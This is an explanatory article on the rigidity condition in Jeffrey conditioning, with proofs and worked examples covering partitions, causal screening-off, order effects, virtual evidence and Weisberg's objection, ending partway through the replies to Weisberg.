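# The rigidity condition in Jeffrey conditioning

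## Jeffrey's rule and the condition it depends on

Jeffrey conditioning is a rule for revising degrees of belief after an experience that makes some propositions more or less likely without making any of them certain. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002) devised it to extend conditioning, the standard Bayesian rule, which applies only when a person becomes certain of something new. He also called it probability kinematics, and according to *The kinematics of belief and desire* he considered it one of his two most important contributions to philosophy.

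Jeffrey's rule is correct only if a condition called rigidity holds. An experience may change how probable a person considers each of several alternatives, but it must not change what the person believes on the supposition that any one of them is true. Some authors call this condition invariance or sufficiency.

### Conditioning and its two parts

A person's prior p gives their probabilities before a change of mind, and their posterior q gives their probabilities afterwards. Each probability is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, where 1 is certainty. The beliefs held at one time are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. For instance, if two propositions cannot both be true, their probabilities must add up to the probability that one or the other is true.

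The conditional probability of H given E is p(H|E) = p(HE)/p(E), where HE is the proposition that H and E are both true and p(E) is above zero. It measures how likely the person takes H to be on the supposition that E. A partition is a set of mutually exclusive propositions that together cover every possibility, and each of these propositions is a cell. Since H must be true together with exactly one cell or not at all, coherence yields the law of total probability:

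p(H) = Σ p(E) p(H|E), summed over the cells E.

These laws apply to p and q separately, so a person could move from any coherent set of beliefs to any other without breaking them. Conditioning connects p and q by requiring that, when the person learns that D is true, the new probability of every proposition H equals its old probability conditional on D, q(H) = p(H|D).

Jeffrey's chapter *Probability* takes this rule apart. Conditioning on D is equivalent to two conditions holding together:

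- Certainty: q(D) = 1.
- Rigidity relative to D: q(H|D) = p(H|D) for every proposition H.

If the person conditions on D, then q(H) = p(H|D) for every H. Taking H to be D gives q(D) = p(D|D) = 1, so D is certain. Because q(D) = 1, q(H|D) = q(HD)/q(D) = q(HD). By the conditioning rule, q(HD) = p(HD|D) = p(H|D), so q(H|D) = p(H|D), which is rigidity. Conversely, if D is certain, then q(H) = q(HD) = q(H|D), and if rigidity also holds, this equals p(H|D).

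Rigidity is easy to forget because textbook cases of learning mention only that someone becomes certain of a proposition. Jeffrey (2004), in *Probability Dynamics; Collaboration*, warns that becoming certain of D is not enough to make conditioning on D appropriate. The experience that makes someone certain of D may also provide other information. For example, someone who sees that a jelly bean is green may also notice the shade of green.

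Rigidity relative to D can also be stated in terms of odds. If propositions L and M each imply D, their odds must stay the same: q(L)/q(M) = p(L)/p(M). Conditioning therefore discards every possibility outside D and scales up the possibilities inside D by a common factor.

### Evidence that nobody can put into a sentence

Jeffrey objected to the requirement that evidence be certain, first in his Princeton dissertation, *Contributions to the Theory of Inductive Probability* (1957), and then in chapter 11 of *The Logic of Decision* (1965, second edition 1983). The chapter opens with the limits of conditioning. His best-known example is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. It looks green, but the observer allows that it might be blue, or just possibly violet. Seeing the cloth changes the probabilities of the three colours without making any of them certain.

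The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. Bogen (2017), in *Notes to Theory and Observation in Science*, credits Jeffrey with showing how to do what Lewis thought impossible. Frank Ramsey had already objected to a similar view in Keynes, who held that a rational degree of belief depends on what a person knows for certain. Ramsey argued that seeming to perceive or remember something, even without being sure of it, gives some ground for believing it.

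A defender of conditioning can answer that the observer of the cloth did become certain of something, if only of how the cloth looked, and should condition on that. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey asks which proposition this would be. It cannot be just any newly certain proposition, because there may be many, and conditioning on different ones gives different posteriors. The natural response is to condition on all of them at once, but Jeffrey thinks even their conjunction will often leave out too much of what changed the person's beliefs.

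He supports this with an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. Someone is about to play a record of an actor reading Shakespeare. You are sure that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and you give each a probability of about 0.5. As soon as you hear the voice, your probability for Gielgud rises to about 0.9. You are right to respond to definite features of the sound, but you cannot describe them in a sentence that you now fully believe. Such a sentence would be immensely long, and you would not recognise it if somebody else wrote it out.

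Jeffrey sees nothing irrational in this inability. People recognise friends by face, voice or handwriting, and food by look and smell, and few could say which features they relied on. Jeffrey grants that there surely is definite evidence in the Gielgud case, even if the listener cannot express it. But to condition on the long sentence, the listener would need to have had a probability for Gielgud given that sentence before the record started, and no actual listener has one. The listener does have new probabilities for Olivier and Gielgud, and the problem is how to get from these to new probabilities for everything else.

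### The rule, its proof and its converse

Suppose that an experience changes the probabilities of the cells of a partition, each of which had a positive prior probability, and that rigidity holds relative to every cell: q(H|E) = p(H|E) for every proposition H and every cell E. The posterior is coherent, so the law of total probability applies to it:

q(H) = Σ q(E) q(H|E).

Rigidity allows the old conditional probabilities to stand in for the new ones:

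q(H) = Σ q(E) p(H|E).

The last line is Jeffrey's rule. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one cell receives the whole of the new probability.

The converse also holds, so that anyone whose change of mind fits the rule has changed in a rigid way. Assume that the formula is true of every proposition, pick a cell F with q(F) above zero, and apply the formula to HF. Every other cell excludes F and so contributes nothing to the sum. What remains is q(HF) = q(F) p(HF|F) = q(F) p(H|F). Dividing both sides by q(F) gives q(H|F) = p(H|F). (If a cell ends with probability zero, q has no conditional probabilities given that cell, and rigidity demands nothing there.)

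Jeffrey applies the rule to the recording by adding the hypothesis that the reader loved the actress Vivien Leigh. You thought this likely of Olivier, who married her, and unlikely of Gielgud, and the voice gives you no reason to change either judgment. If the two conditional probabilities are, say, 0.8 and 0.1, the hypothesis had a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 before the recording started and has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17 afterwards. The probability falls only because you now think the reader is more likely to be Gielgud.

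A medical example in *Probability* has three cells. A pathologist examines tissue that a surgeon has removed from a pancreatic tumour. She is sure that exactly one of three diagnoses is correct, and the microscope does not settle which. It leaves her with these probabilities:

| Diagnosis | Probability after the examination | Probability of surviving five years, given the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
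| Islet cell carcinoma | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| Ductal cell carcinoma | 1/6 | 0.6 |
| Benign tumour | 1/2 | 0.9 |

By stipulation, the examination has not affected the survival figures in the last column. Her new probability that the patient will survive for five years is then (1/3)(0.4) + (1/6)(0.6) + (1/2)(0.9), or about 0.683. This is an average of the three values she would have reached if she had been sure of one diagnosis or another, weighted by her new probability for each diagnosis.

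The calculation does not use her earlier probabilities for the three diagnoses. A colleague who began with quite different ones, but who shared her survival figures and reached the same 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 after examining the slide, would also arrive at 0.683. The rule also does not cover how she got those three numbers from the slide. They are inputs, and getting them right depends on her skill as a pathologist.

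### What justifies the rule

Jeffrey claims that coherence alone justifies his rule where rigidity holds, and that nothing justifies it where rigidity fails. Suppose that the pathologist keeps her survival figures and adopts the new probabilities for the diagnoses, but puts survival at 0.75. Her new beliefs then violate the law of total probability, whatever she believed before. The converse proof supports Jeffrey's second claim. If her conditional probabilities have changed for some cell that she still thinks possible, the formula must give at least one proposition a probability that conflicts with her other new beliefs.

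Jeffrey treats ordinary conditioning the same way, as right when certainty and rigidity both hold and as having no authority otherwise. This leaves open whether a rational person must keep the conditional probabilities fixed. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* points out that Jeffrey did not think rigidity holds in general. His wider view, radical probabilism, is that rational changes of belief need not rest on certainties or follow one fixed rule.

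Some theorems might seem to offer the rule a stronger defence. May and Harper, Williams, and Diaconis and Zabell showed that, on various measures of distance between probability functions, Jeffrey's rule gives the posterior closest to the prior. One could then argue that a reasonable person changes no more than the experience requires, and so should follow the rule. For one common measure, relative entropy, a short calculation shows why the result holds. The relative entropy of q from p is the sum, over all the possible worlds w, of q(w) log(q(w)/p(w)), and for any partition it splits into

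Σ q(E) log(q(E)/p(E)) + Σ q(E) D(E),

where D(E) is the relative entropy of the new conditional probabilities within E from the old ones. Once the experience has fixed the new probabilities of the cells, the sum on the left cannot change. The sum on the right is never negative, and it is zero exactly when q is rigid on the partition. So the rigid posterior is the closest one available.

Jeffrey found these theorems interesting but denied that they justify anything. He argues that we already knew his rule is equivalent to rigidity, and that what we learn from the theorems is that we have adequate concepts of closeness. He thought the theorems were useful for suggesting how to revise beliefs when rigidity holds on no interesting partition. His denial seems right, because the minimisation takes only the prior and the new cell probabilities as inputs, so it selects the rigid posterior whatever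 else the experience contained. If the pathologist had also seen something under the microscope that was relevant to survival given one of the diagnoses, the closest posterior would not reflect it.

### Finest and coarsest partitions

Jeffrey's rule depends on rigidity, but rigidity is easy to satisfy as a formal condition. Suppose there are finitely many possible worlds, and let each world be its own cell of the partition. Given that a particular world is actual, a proposition H is either certainly true or certainly false, and no experience can change which. Each conditional probability is therefore 0 or 1 and stays the same after the update, so rigidity holds. Every change of belief on a finite space thus counts as Jeffrey conditioning on the finest partition, provided that it gives no positive probability to a world that had none.

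On the finest partition, Jeffrey's rule doesn't help anyone revise their beliefs, because they must supply a new probability for every world, which leaves the rule nothing to compute. Jeffrey describes this as starting over from scratch. Shattuck and Wagner (2022), in *A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot*, call it total reassessment and set the case aside for that reason.

They also give a test for whether a coarser partition will do. Rigidity holds on a partition exactly when the ratio q(w)/p(w) is the same for all the worlds within any one cell. The odds form of rigidity makes this plain, since worlds in the same cell must keep their odds against one another and can only grow or shrink by a common factor. The recording, with the figures used above, has four worlds:

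| World | Prior p | Posterior q | q/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olivier, who loved Leigh | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Olivier, who did not | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Gielgud, who loved Leigh | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| Gielgud, who did not | 0.45 | 0.81 | 1.8 |

The ratio takes only two values, one in the Olivier worlds and the other in the Gielgud worlds. Diaconis and Zabell proved that, in general, the coarsest partition on which a given change is rigid puts two worlds in the same cell exactly when their ratios are equal. Any coarser partition would put worlds with different ratios in the same cell, and the change would not be rigid on it.

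Suppose the listener had instead ended up with 0.09, 0.01, 0.10 and 0.80 for the same four worlds. The probabilities of Olivier and Gielgud are still 0.1 and 0.9, but the ratios are now 0.225, 0.1, 2 and about 1.78. Because they are all different, the change is rigid only on the finest partition. Gyenis and Rédei named the set of such posteriors the Bayes blind spot of the prior, and proved that on a finite space it contains all posteriors except a set of measure zero. Shattuck and Wagner extended the result to countably infinite sets of worlds, with a suitably chosen measure. The blind spot is so large because a posterior outside it must give at least two worlds exactly equal ratios, and a posterior picked at random will almost never do that.

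People do not pick their posteriors at random, however, so the size of the blind spot is little evidence of how often real changes of belief are rigid. A voice on a record may bear only on who is speaking, in which case worlds with the same speaker keep their odds relative to one another. A change that keeps the odds between just two worlds out of a million also falls outside the blind spot, but the person would still have to reassess nearly all the probabilities individually.

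Computing the ratios also requires the whole of q, so someone in the listener's position can use them only afterwards, to find out whether the change was rigid on some partition. But a person who wants to use Jeffrey's rule has to choose the partition first, using only the experience and the old beliefs. Its cells must be few and familiar enough for the person to judge their new probabilities directly, as the listener can with two actors and the pathologist with three diagnoses. The person then has to decide whether rigidity holds on such a coarse partition.

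## How to tell whether rigidity holds

Jeffrey works through the jelly bean example he used as a warning in *Changing your Mind; Conditioning*. A bag contains blue beans, which are all grape, and green beans, half of them lime and half mint. Before you look, your probability of mint given green is 1/2. You pull out a green bean and notice its shade. You know that among beans of that shade mint is twice as common as lime, so your probability of mint is now 2/3. Since you are certain that the bean is green, your probability of mint given green is also 2/3, and rigidity has failed.

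A telegram from a completely reliable source, with only the word "green" on it, would have left that probability at 1/2. The telegram and the glance make you certain of the same proposition, but they affect the odds between the shades differently. If you started with even odds between a lime-looking and a mint-looking shade, the telegram keeps them even, whereas seeing the mint-looking shade reduces the odds on the lime-looking one to zero. The odds form of rigidity requires the odds between any two propositions that imply "green" to stay the same, so you can tell from the shades that the glance violates it, without working out anything about flavours.

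Yablo (2026) points out in *Fine-Grained Evidence* that when people learn that E is true, they often also change their views about how it is true. He thinks a non-rigid update is preferable in such cases. His rule, active conditioning, lets an experience change both the probability of E and the probabilities, given E, of the facts that could make E true. In the bean example, those facts are plausibly the shades. But one can also keep Jeffrey's rule and make each shade a cell.

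### A glimpse of the bean

The choice of cells matters just as much when the evidence is uncertain. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that you glimpse the bean in poor light:

| Bean | Probability before | Probability after | Chance of mint | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Light green | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| Dark green | 0.25 | 0.70 | 2/3 | 2.8 |

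On the partition into green and blue, green now has probability 0.8, and the probability of mint given green was 0.5 before the glimpse, so Jeffrey's rule gives mint a probability of 0.40. On the partition by shade, it gives (0.1)(1/3) + (0.7)(2/3) = 0.50. The second answer is correct because the glimpse changed the odds of light green to dark green from 1:1 to 1:7. This raised the probability of mint given green to 0.625, but the first calculation still used 0.5.

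The last column shows the ratio test from the previous section. Blue and light green have the same ratio, so the coarsest partition on which this glimpse is rigid has two cells, dark green and everything else. The rule gives 0.50 on that partition too. The glimpse is not rigid on the more obvious partition into green and blue, because light green and dark green have different ratios.

### Screening off

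To choose a partition in advance, look at how the experience is related to the possibilities inside each cell. Suppose for the moment that you could write the experience down as a proposition e, so that your posterior for any H should be p(H|e). Rigidity for H then requires, for every cell E that e leaves possible,

p(H|Ee) = p(H|E).

Rigidity means that each cell screens off the experience e from H, so given the cell, e provides no further information about H. Rigidity holds for every H when, within each cell, e is equally likely at every world. By Bayes' theorem, q(w)/p(w) = p(e|w)/p(e) for each world w. Since p(e) is the same for all worlds, the ratio is constant within a cell exactly when p(e|w) is.

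Nobody can write e down in the Gielgud case, but the listener can often still apply the test, because it requires only a comparison within each cell. For the cell in which the reader is Gielgud, the listener asks whether a voice like that would be any more likely if Gielgud loved Vivien Leigh than if he did not. If the listener is sure it would not be, they can use Jeffrey's rule for that hypothesis.

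Rigidity is much harder to achieve for every H. The blog post *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* argues that the cells must be far finer than Jeffrey's examples suggest and must include hypotheses about the lighting, the observer's eyes and whether the observer is dreaming. For example, if the cloth seen by candlelight is in fact blue, its looking green is a sign of odd lighting. The experience therefore changes the probability of odd lighting given blue, so rigidity fails for that hypothesis. The post concludes that Jeffrey's rule loses much of its advantage over ordinary conditioning, because a suitable partition may be about as hard to find as a suitable evidence sentence.

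This is a serious objection to using three colours as the partition for everything the observer believes. It matters less if the observer only wants to know whether the cloth will match the curtains. Given the true colour of the cloth, the lighting at the time is irrelevant to the match, so the three colours can serve as cells. The observer would need a finer partition to revise beliefs about the lighting.

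### What else you might have been told

Statisticians call equal likelihood within a cell "coarsening at random", because they picture a process that picks a world and then picks some less specific truth about it to reveal. The condition is that the process is equally likely to reveal that truth in every world where it holds.

The three prisoners puzzle shows how rigidity can fail. Prisoner a knows that two of the three prisoners a, b and c will die, and gives each a 1/3 chance of survival. He asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die, and the jailer names b. If a conditions on the proposition that b will die, his own chance of survival rises to 1/2. Whether that is correct depends on how the jailer chooses a name. If c is the survivor, the jailer has to name b. If a is the survivor, the jailer can name either b or c. If he chooses by tossing a coin, he is half as likely to name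 b when a survives as when c survives, so a's chance stays at 1/3. If he names b whenever he truthfully can, he is equally likely to name b in both cases, and 1/2 is correct. Rigidity holds in Jeffrey's telegram example only because the sender would have written "green" whatever the shade.

Grünwald and Halpern (2002), in *Updating Probabilities*, extend the condition to observations that assign probabilities to the cells of a partition. They compare a "naive" space, which contains only the worlds of interest, with a "sophisticated" one, which also includes what the person might have observed in each world. They prove that Jeffrey's rule on the naive space agrees with ordinary conditioning on the sophisticated one exactly when the observation is equally likely at all the worlds within each cell, though its likelihood may differ between cells. The theorem assumes that the observation is accurate,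 meaning that the cells have the stated probabilities given that the person made it.

Grünwald and Halpern think that people can seldom count on this condition. Even for ordinary conditioning, it is guaranteed only when the true world determines what the person will observe. If there are two possible reports, and both might be true but need not be, the condition cannot hold for both. With three possible reports it can hold, but only in a few special arrangements, such as when exactly two are true. They call the version for Jeffrey's rule even more stringent, and conclude that neither rule is justified on the naive space except in quite special cases.

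These results concern whole sets of possible observations, but a person updating has made only one. If the jailer names b whenever he can, conditioning is right when a hears "b" and wrong when he hears "c", since the jailer would name c only if b were the survivor. The impossibility result for two reports applies to this jailer, but that is no reason for a to distrust the update he actually makes. Grünwald and Halpern also describe a process that always satisfies the condition for Jeffrey's rule. It picks an observation, then a cell with the probability that the observation assigns to it, and then a world within the cell by odds that do not depend on the observation. So I read their work as a reason to think about how the evidence reached you, not as an estimate of how often Jeffrey's rule fails.

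### A positive reason for rigidity

Sometimes a symmetry in the problem shows that the condition holds. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, consider the next three patients to undergo an operation. With 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, there are eight possible sequences, from 000 to 111. The initial probabilities are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the results makes no difference to them. So 001, 010 and 100 are equally probable, and so are 110, 101 and 011. We then hear news about how often the operation has succeeded elsewhere. This is evidence about how many of the three patients will do well, but not about the order, so the new probabilities should be exchangeable too.

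Let the cells be the four possible numbers of successes. Given exactly one success, or exactly two, each of the three possible sequences has probability 1/3 before and after the news. Rigidity therefore holds, and the person has to reassess four probabilities instead of eight. If the new values for zero, one, two and three successes are 0.01, 0.10, 0.38 and 0.51, the probability that the first patient does well is (0.10)(1/3) + (0.38)(2/3) + 0.51, or about 0.80.

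The argument depends on what the news contains. A report that surgeons elsewhere had improved with practice would make 001 more probable than 100, so partitioning by the number of successes would no longer be sufficient.

### Reading the test from a causal graph

Few problems are so symmetrical, but people often know something about what causes what. Schwan and Stern (2017), in *A causal understanding of when and when not to Jeffrey conditionalize*, use such knowledge to decide when the rule applies. They focus on ineffable learning, in which a person learns something but becomes certain of nothing that they can express. They argue that Jeffrey's rule is rational in some of these cases and irrational in others, and they use d-separation, a criterion from causal modelling, to distinguish them.

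A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Two variables are d-separated given a third if fixing the third's value leaves no open path between them. Along a chain (X → Y → Z) or from a common cause (X ← Y → Z), information passes between X and Z until you fix Y. If Y is a common effect (X → Y ← Z), the path is closed until you fix Y or one of its effects. The graph implies that d-separated variables are independent given the variable you fixed.

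Suppose the jelly bean's maker picks a dye to suit the flavour, so that flavour affects shade and shade affects what you see. Fixing the shade blocks the only path from the flavour to what you see, but fixing only that the bean is green leaves the path open, since the shade can still vary.

Common effects are easier to overlook. An example from *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026), with one addition, illustrates the danger. Alice works in an office where a fire would probably set off the alarm, and the alarm would probably lead to an evacuation. The probability of a fire is 0.005, and the alarm goes off with probability 0.98 if there is a fire and 0.15 if there is not. The addition is that power faults, which are independent of fires, cause some of the false alarms. Alice, out of earshot of the alarm, sees the lights flicker. She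 suspects a power fault, and her probability that the alarm has gone off rises from 0.154 to 0.8.

| Proposition | Before | Jeffrey's rule on alarm/no alarm | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm has gone off | 0.154 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The building is evacuated | 0.160 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| There is a fire | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.005 |

Jeffrey's rule gives the right probability for the evacuation but makes a fire five times as probable as it should be. Flickering lights are no evidence of fire by themselves, but they suggest another explanation for the alarm, so the probability of fire given the alarm falls from about 0.03 to about 0.006. In the graph, the alarm is a common effect of fires and power faults, so conditioning on it opens a path between the flicker and the fire. It also blocks the path from the flicker to the evacuation, which is downstream of the alarm. After a single experience,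 rigidity can therefore hold on a partition for one hypothesis and fail on the same partition for another.

Schwan and Stern add a caveat about "unfaithful" causal systems, in which variables are independent despite an open path between them in the graph. This can happen when two causal routes cancel exactly. Suppose a glimpse suggests that a bean is dark, which makes mint more likely, and that it is glossy, which makes lime more likely. If the two effects are exactly equal, you learn nothing about flavour from the glimpse given that the bean is green. Rigidity then holds for flavour, although you could not infer this from the graph. D-separation is thus a sufficient reason to expect rigidity, while an open path is strong but inconclusive evidence against it. Exact cancellation requires a numerical coincidence, so someone who knows only the graph would be unwise to count on it.

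Gebharter and his co-authors go further and claim that causal models independently justify rigidity. Their argument rests on modularity, the principle that changing one part of a causal model need not change the others. They redraw Alice's graph with no arrow into the alarm but keep the original probabilities. Raising the probability of the alarm then doesn't change any probability conditional on the alarm, so rigidity holds.

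The argument works for supposition, which is their subject. When Alice merely supposes that the alarm has probably gone off, she can stipulate that nothing else has changed, but she can't stipulate what an experience changes. Modularity allows the alarm's probability to change by itself, but it doesn't guarantee that the flickering lights changed nothing else. In the example, they did change something else.

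### When the conditional probabilities are what changes

In other cases the evidence is directly about a conditional probability. The best-known example is Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem, which Grünwald and Halpern discuss. Judy is a soldier lost in a region with a Red half and a Blue half, each divided into a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. She gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. Her headquarters then radios that, if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3:1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area. Her probability of being in that area given Red rises from 1/2 to 3/4, so the change cannot be rigid on the partition into Red and Blue.

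Richard Bradley, in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, proposes a rule for changes of this kind and calls it Adams conditioning, after the philosopher Ernest Adams. Suppose that an experience changes the probabilities of some alternatives B given A, but changes neither the probability of A nor anything conditional on not-A or on A together with one of the alternatives. Then

q(H) = p(H and not-A) + p(A) Σ q(B|A) p(H|AB), summed over the alternatives B.

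For Judy, A is Red territory. The rule gives her 0.375 for the Headquarters Company area in Red, 0.125 for the Second Company area in Red, and still 0.25 for each Blue quadrant. The rule is Jeffrey's rule applied to a partition with three cells, the two Red quadrants and Blue. So Adams conditioning also relies on rigidity, but on a finer partition than the one whose conditional probabilities have changed.

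Choosing the posterior closest to the prior, as measured by relative entropy, gives a different answer. A 3:1 split within Red adds about 0.13 to the relative entropy for each unit of probability that remains in Red, so the total is smallest when some probability moves to Blue, which ends up at about 0.533. Grünwald and Halpern note that the probability of Blue rises whatever odds headquarters might have given, except even odds. That cannot be right as a general policy, because Judy's present probability for Blue must equal the average of her probabilities after the possible messages, weighted by how likely she thinks each message is. If no message could lower her probability and some could raise it, the average would be higher than her present probability.

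Adams conditioning is also correct only if the message is as likely in Blue as it is, on average, in Red. If Judy thought headquarters would be more inclined to describe Red territory to someone who was there, the message should also raise her probability of Red. The condition for keeping p(A) fixed would then fail, and she would have to reassess the probabilities of the three cells directly.

### What people do

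Psychologists have asked whether people keep their conditional probabilities fixed in practice. *Reasoning with uncertain categories* cites experiments by Jiaying Zhao and Daniel Osherson as evidence that in some contexts people approximately follow the law of total probability when asked to estimate its components. Zhao and Osherson's first experiment collected probability estimates for Jeffrey's candlelight example. The second used two other scenarios, one in which rigidity seemed justified and one in which it did not. The answers roughly conformed to Jeffrey's principle, and a repeat of the second experiment with 330 people recruited online gave much the same results.

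A later study, *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012), tested the simpler case in which people become certain of a proposition. Learning that the proposition was true had a larger effect on how probable people judged an event to be than merely supposing it was true. If the participants' answers under supposition were their real conditional probabilities, then those probabilities changed when they learned the proposition, and rigidity failed. The participants may instead have been poor at predicting what they would think. That would also be a problem for anyone using Jeffrey's rule, because the rule uses conditional probabilities judged before the experience.

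## What happens when more evidence arrives

Someone who follows Jeffrey's rule uses the posterior from one experience as the prior for the next. The final probabilities can depend on which experience came first.

### When order matters

Suppose two propositions, A and B, tend to be true together. One experience sets the probability of B to 60%, and another sets the probability of A to 60%. Each update is rigid on its own two-cell partition.

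| Possibility | At the start | B to 60%, then A to 60% | A to 60%, then B to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30% | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| A only | 20% | 18.5% | 20% |
| B only | 20% | 20% | 18.5% |
| Neither | 30% | 20% | 20% |

Raising B from 50% to 60% also raises A from 50% to 52%. When the next experience sets A to 60%, B rises to 61.5%. In the reverse order, B ends at 60% and A at 61.5%. The later experience fixes the probability of one proposition and changes the probability that the earlier experience had fixed for the other.

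The order of the evidence makes no difference in Diaconis and Zabell's example of a thief. Suppose, with invented details, that a detective considers the thief's sex and handedness independent. One clue raises the probability that the thief is left-handed from 10% to 80%, and another raises the probability that the thief is a woman from 50% to 70%. Neither clue affects the other probability, so the detective ends with a 56% probability that the thief is a left-handed woman, whichever clue comes first.

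Diaconis and Zabell proved that, in general, two Jeffrey updates commute exactly when neither update, if made first, would change the probabilities of the cells used by the other. They call this condition Jeffrey independence. It fails for A and B because setting B's probability to 60% changes A's to 52%.

Some philosophers have thought it a defect of Jeffrey conditioning that the order of the evidence can matter. Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, traces their complaint to two assumptions. He accepts that learning the same things in a different order should lead to the same beliefs, but considers it profoundly mistaken to assume that learning the same thing always produces the same new probabilities. Rudolf Carnap had made this point in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s, explaining that a new probability reflects everything the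 person knows, including what they knew before the latest experience.

The table supports Carnap. If the experience about A comes second, it moves the odds on A from 52:48 to 60:40, a factor of about 1.38. If it comes first, it moves them from even to 60:40, a factor of 1.5. The larger factor means stronger evidence, so the two columns do not describe the same pair of experiences in a different order. Marc Lange defended Jeffrey's rule this way in 2000. *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* (2019) summarises his argument as the claim that reversing the inputs to the rule does not reverse the experiences behind them.

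### Virtual evidence

Lange's reply answers the objection to the rule, but a person may still want to describe an experience in a way that does not depend on what came before it. They can do this with virtual evidence, by using a likelihood ratio to state how strongly the experience favours each cell over the others, then multiplying the old odds by that ratio.

Suppose that one experience favours A over not-A by 3:2 and another favours B over not-B by 3:2. Each possibility in the table gets a factor of 3 or 2 from each experience:

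| Possibility | At the start | Factor for A | Factor for B | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 | 3 | 3 | 270 | 43% |
| A only | 20 | 3 | 2 | 120 | 19% |
| B only | 20 | 2 | 3 | 120 | 19% |
| Neither | 30 | 2 | 2 | 120 | 19% |

Dividing each product by their total, 630, gives the last column. The order of the experiences can't affect the result because the order of multiplication doesn't affect the product. After the experience about A alone, A has a probability of 60%, as in the Jeffrey update. The methods differ at the second step, where the news about B raises the probability of A further under virtual evidence, to about 62%.

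According to Wagner, the philosopher Hartry Field was the first to rewrite Jeffrey's rule in terms of such ratios, in 1978. Field took his inputs to measure the direct effect of a sensory stimulus, and Daniel Garber objected that repeating the stimulus would then drive a person towards certainty. Ten glances at the same cloth in the same candlelight, each worth 3:2 in favour of green, would take someone from even odds to a probability of 98%. This result is absurd because it counts each glance at full strength. Given the first glance, the second was likely to look the same whatever the colour of the cloth, so its ratio should be close to 1:1. Wagner regrets that Garber's example led philosophers to ignore Field's mathematics, which does not depend on the claim about stimuli.

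Jeffrey later tried to simplify Field's method by multiplying probabilities instead of odds. This does not always work, since doubling a probability above 1/2, for instance, gives a number greater than 1. In Jeffrey's own worked example, once Wagner has corrected the arithmetic, the intermediate probabilities add up to 441/437. Jeffrey found that he could fix this by rescaling the numbers to add up to 1, but he never discussed it in print. He already had a better method from his work with Michael Hendrickson, which uses ratios of new to old odds. Wagner proved that two updates commute if each experience has the same odds ratios in either order, and that the converse holds under mild conditions.

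Rigidity is still needed when the input is stated as a ratio. Let u(E) be the factor for cell E. The update multiplies the probability of every world w in E by u(E) and divides by a total N, so q(w)/p(w) is the same throughout the cell and the update passes the ratio test for rigidity. Every virtual-evidence update is therefore a Jeffrey update on the same partition, with u(E)p(E)/N as the new probability of each cell. If the experience also changed the odds between worlds inside a cell, both methods are wrong by the same amount.

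The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who popularised virtual evidence in the 1980s, claimed that people can judge more easily when it applies than when Jeffrey's rule does. He treated an uncertain experience as if it were a definite report, so the person must ask whether anything besides the true cell would make that report more or less likely. To answer this screening-off question, people have to consider how the evidence came about, which they often know something about. In Jeffrey's formulation, they ask whether their conditional probabilities have changed, and they can easily answer "no" without thinking about the source of the evidence. Pearl's claim seems right to that extent. But his method also requires a ratio for what the evidence alone contributed, and the pathologist may find it easier to say how probable each diagnosis now is than to give that ratio for the slide.

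### Evidence that undermines earlier evidence

Later information can also change how strongly an earlier experience supports a belief. If you see a jelly bean that looks red and then learn that the light in the room is tinted red, your confidence that the bean is red should fall. Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2009 that Jeffrey's rule cannot produce this drop.

Let R be the proposition that the bean is red and T the proposition that the light is tinted. Before you look, the two are independent, since the lighting in a room is no guide to the colour of a bean: p(T|R) = p(T|not-R) = p(T). If you update on the partition into R and not-R, rigidity keeps both conditional probabilities where they were. The law of total probability then gives

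q(T) = q(R) p(T) + q(not-R) p(T) = p(T).

So q(T|R) = q(T), and T is still independent of R after you look. Since independence is symmetric, q(R|T) = q(R). When you later learn that the light is tinted and condition on it, the probability that the bean is red does not change.

This goes wrong in the following example. Suppose the bean is red with probability 0.5 and, independently, the light is tinted with probability 0.1. The bean looks red with probability 0.9 if it is red or the light is tinted, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. We then observe that the bean looks red.

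| Possibility | Before the look | Chance of looking red | After the look | Jeffrey's rule on red/not red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, tinted | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Red, not tinted | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Not red, tinted | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.017 |
| Not red, not tinted | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.150 |

Red has a probability of 0.83 in both of the last two columns. When you learn of the tint, only the two tinted rows remain. With all four possibilities as cells, those two rows have equal probabilities, so red falls to 0.5, its original value. With the partition into red and not red, red stays at 0.83.

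The columns differ only when the bean is not red. A bean that looks red but isn't suggests odd lighting, as with the blue cloth that looks green by candlelight, so the probability of a tint given "not red" should rise from 0.1 to 0.5. Jeffrey's rule, applied to the two cells "red" and "not red", keeps it at 0.1. Virtual evidence on the same two cells fails in the same way, because the look favours red over not red by 5:1 and applying that ratio gives exactly the last column.

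### Replies to Weisberg

The simplest reply is that nobody should have used the rule on that partition. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, points out that rigidity clearly fails on that partition and that a suitable one allows exactly the revision Weisberg wants. In the illustration, the four-cell partition is suitable. A two-cell partition also works if one cell is "neither red nor tinted" and the other is everything else, because the look was equally likely in the three remaining possibilities.

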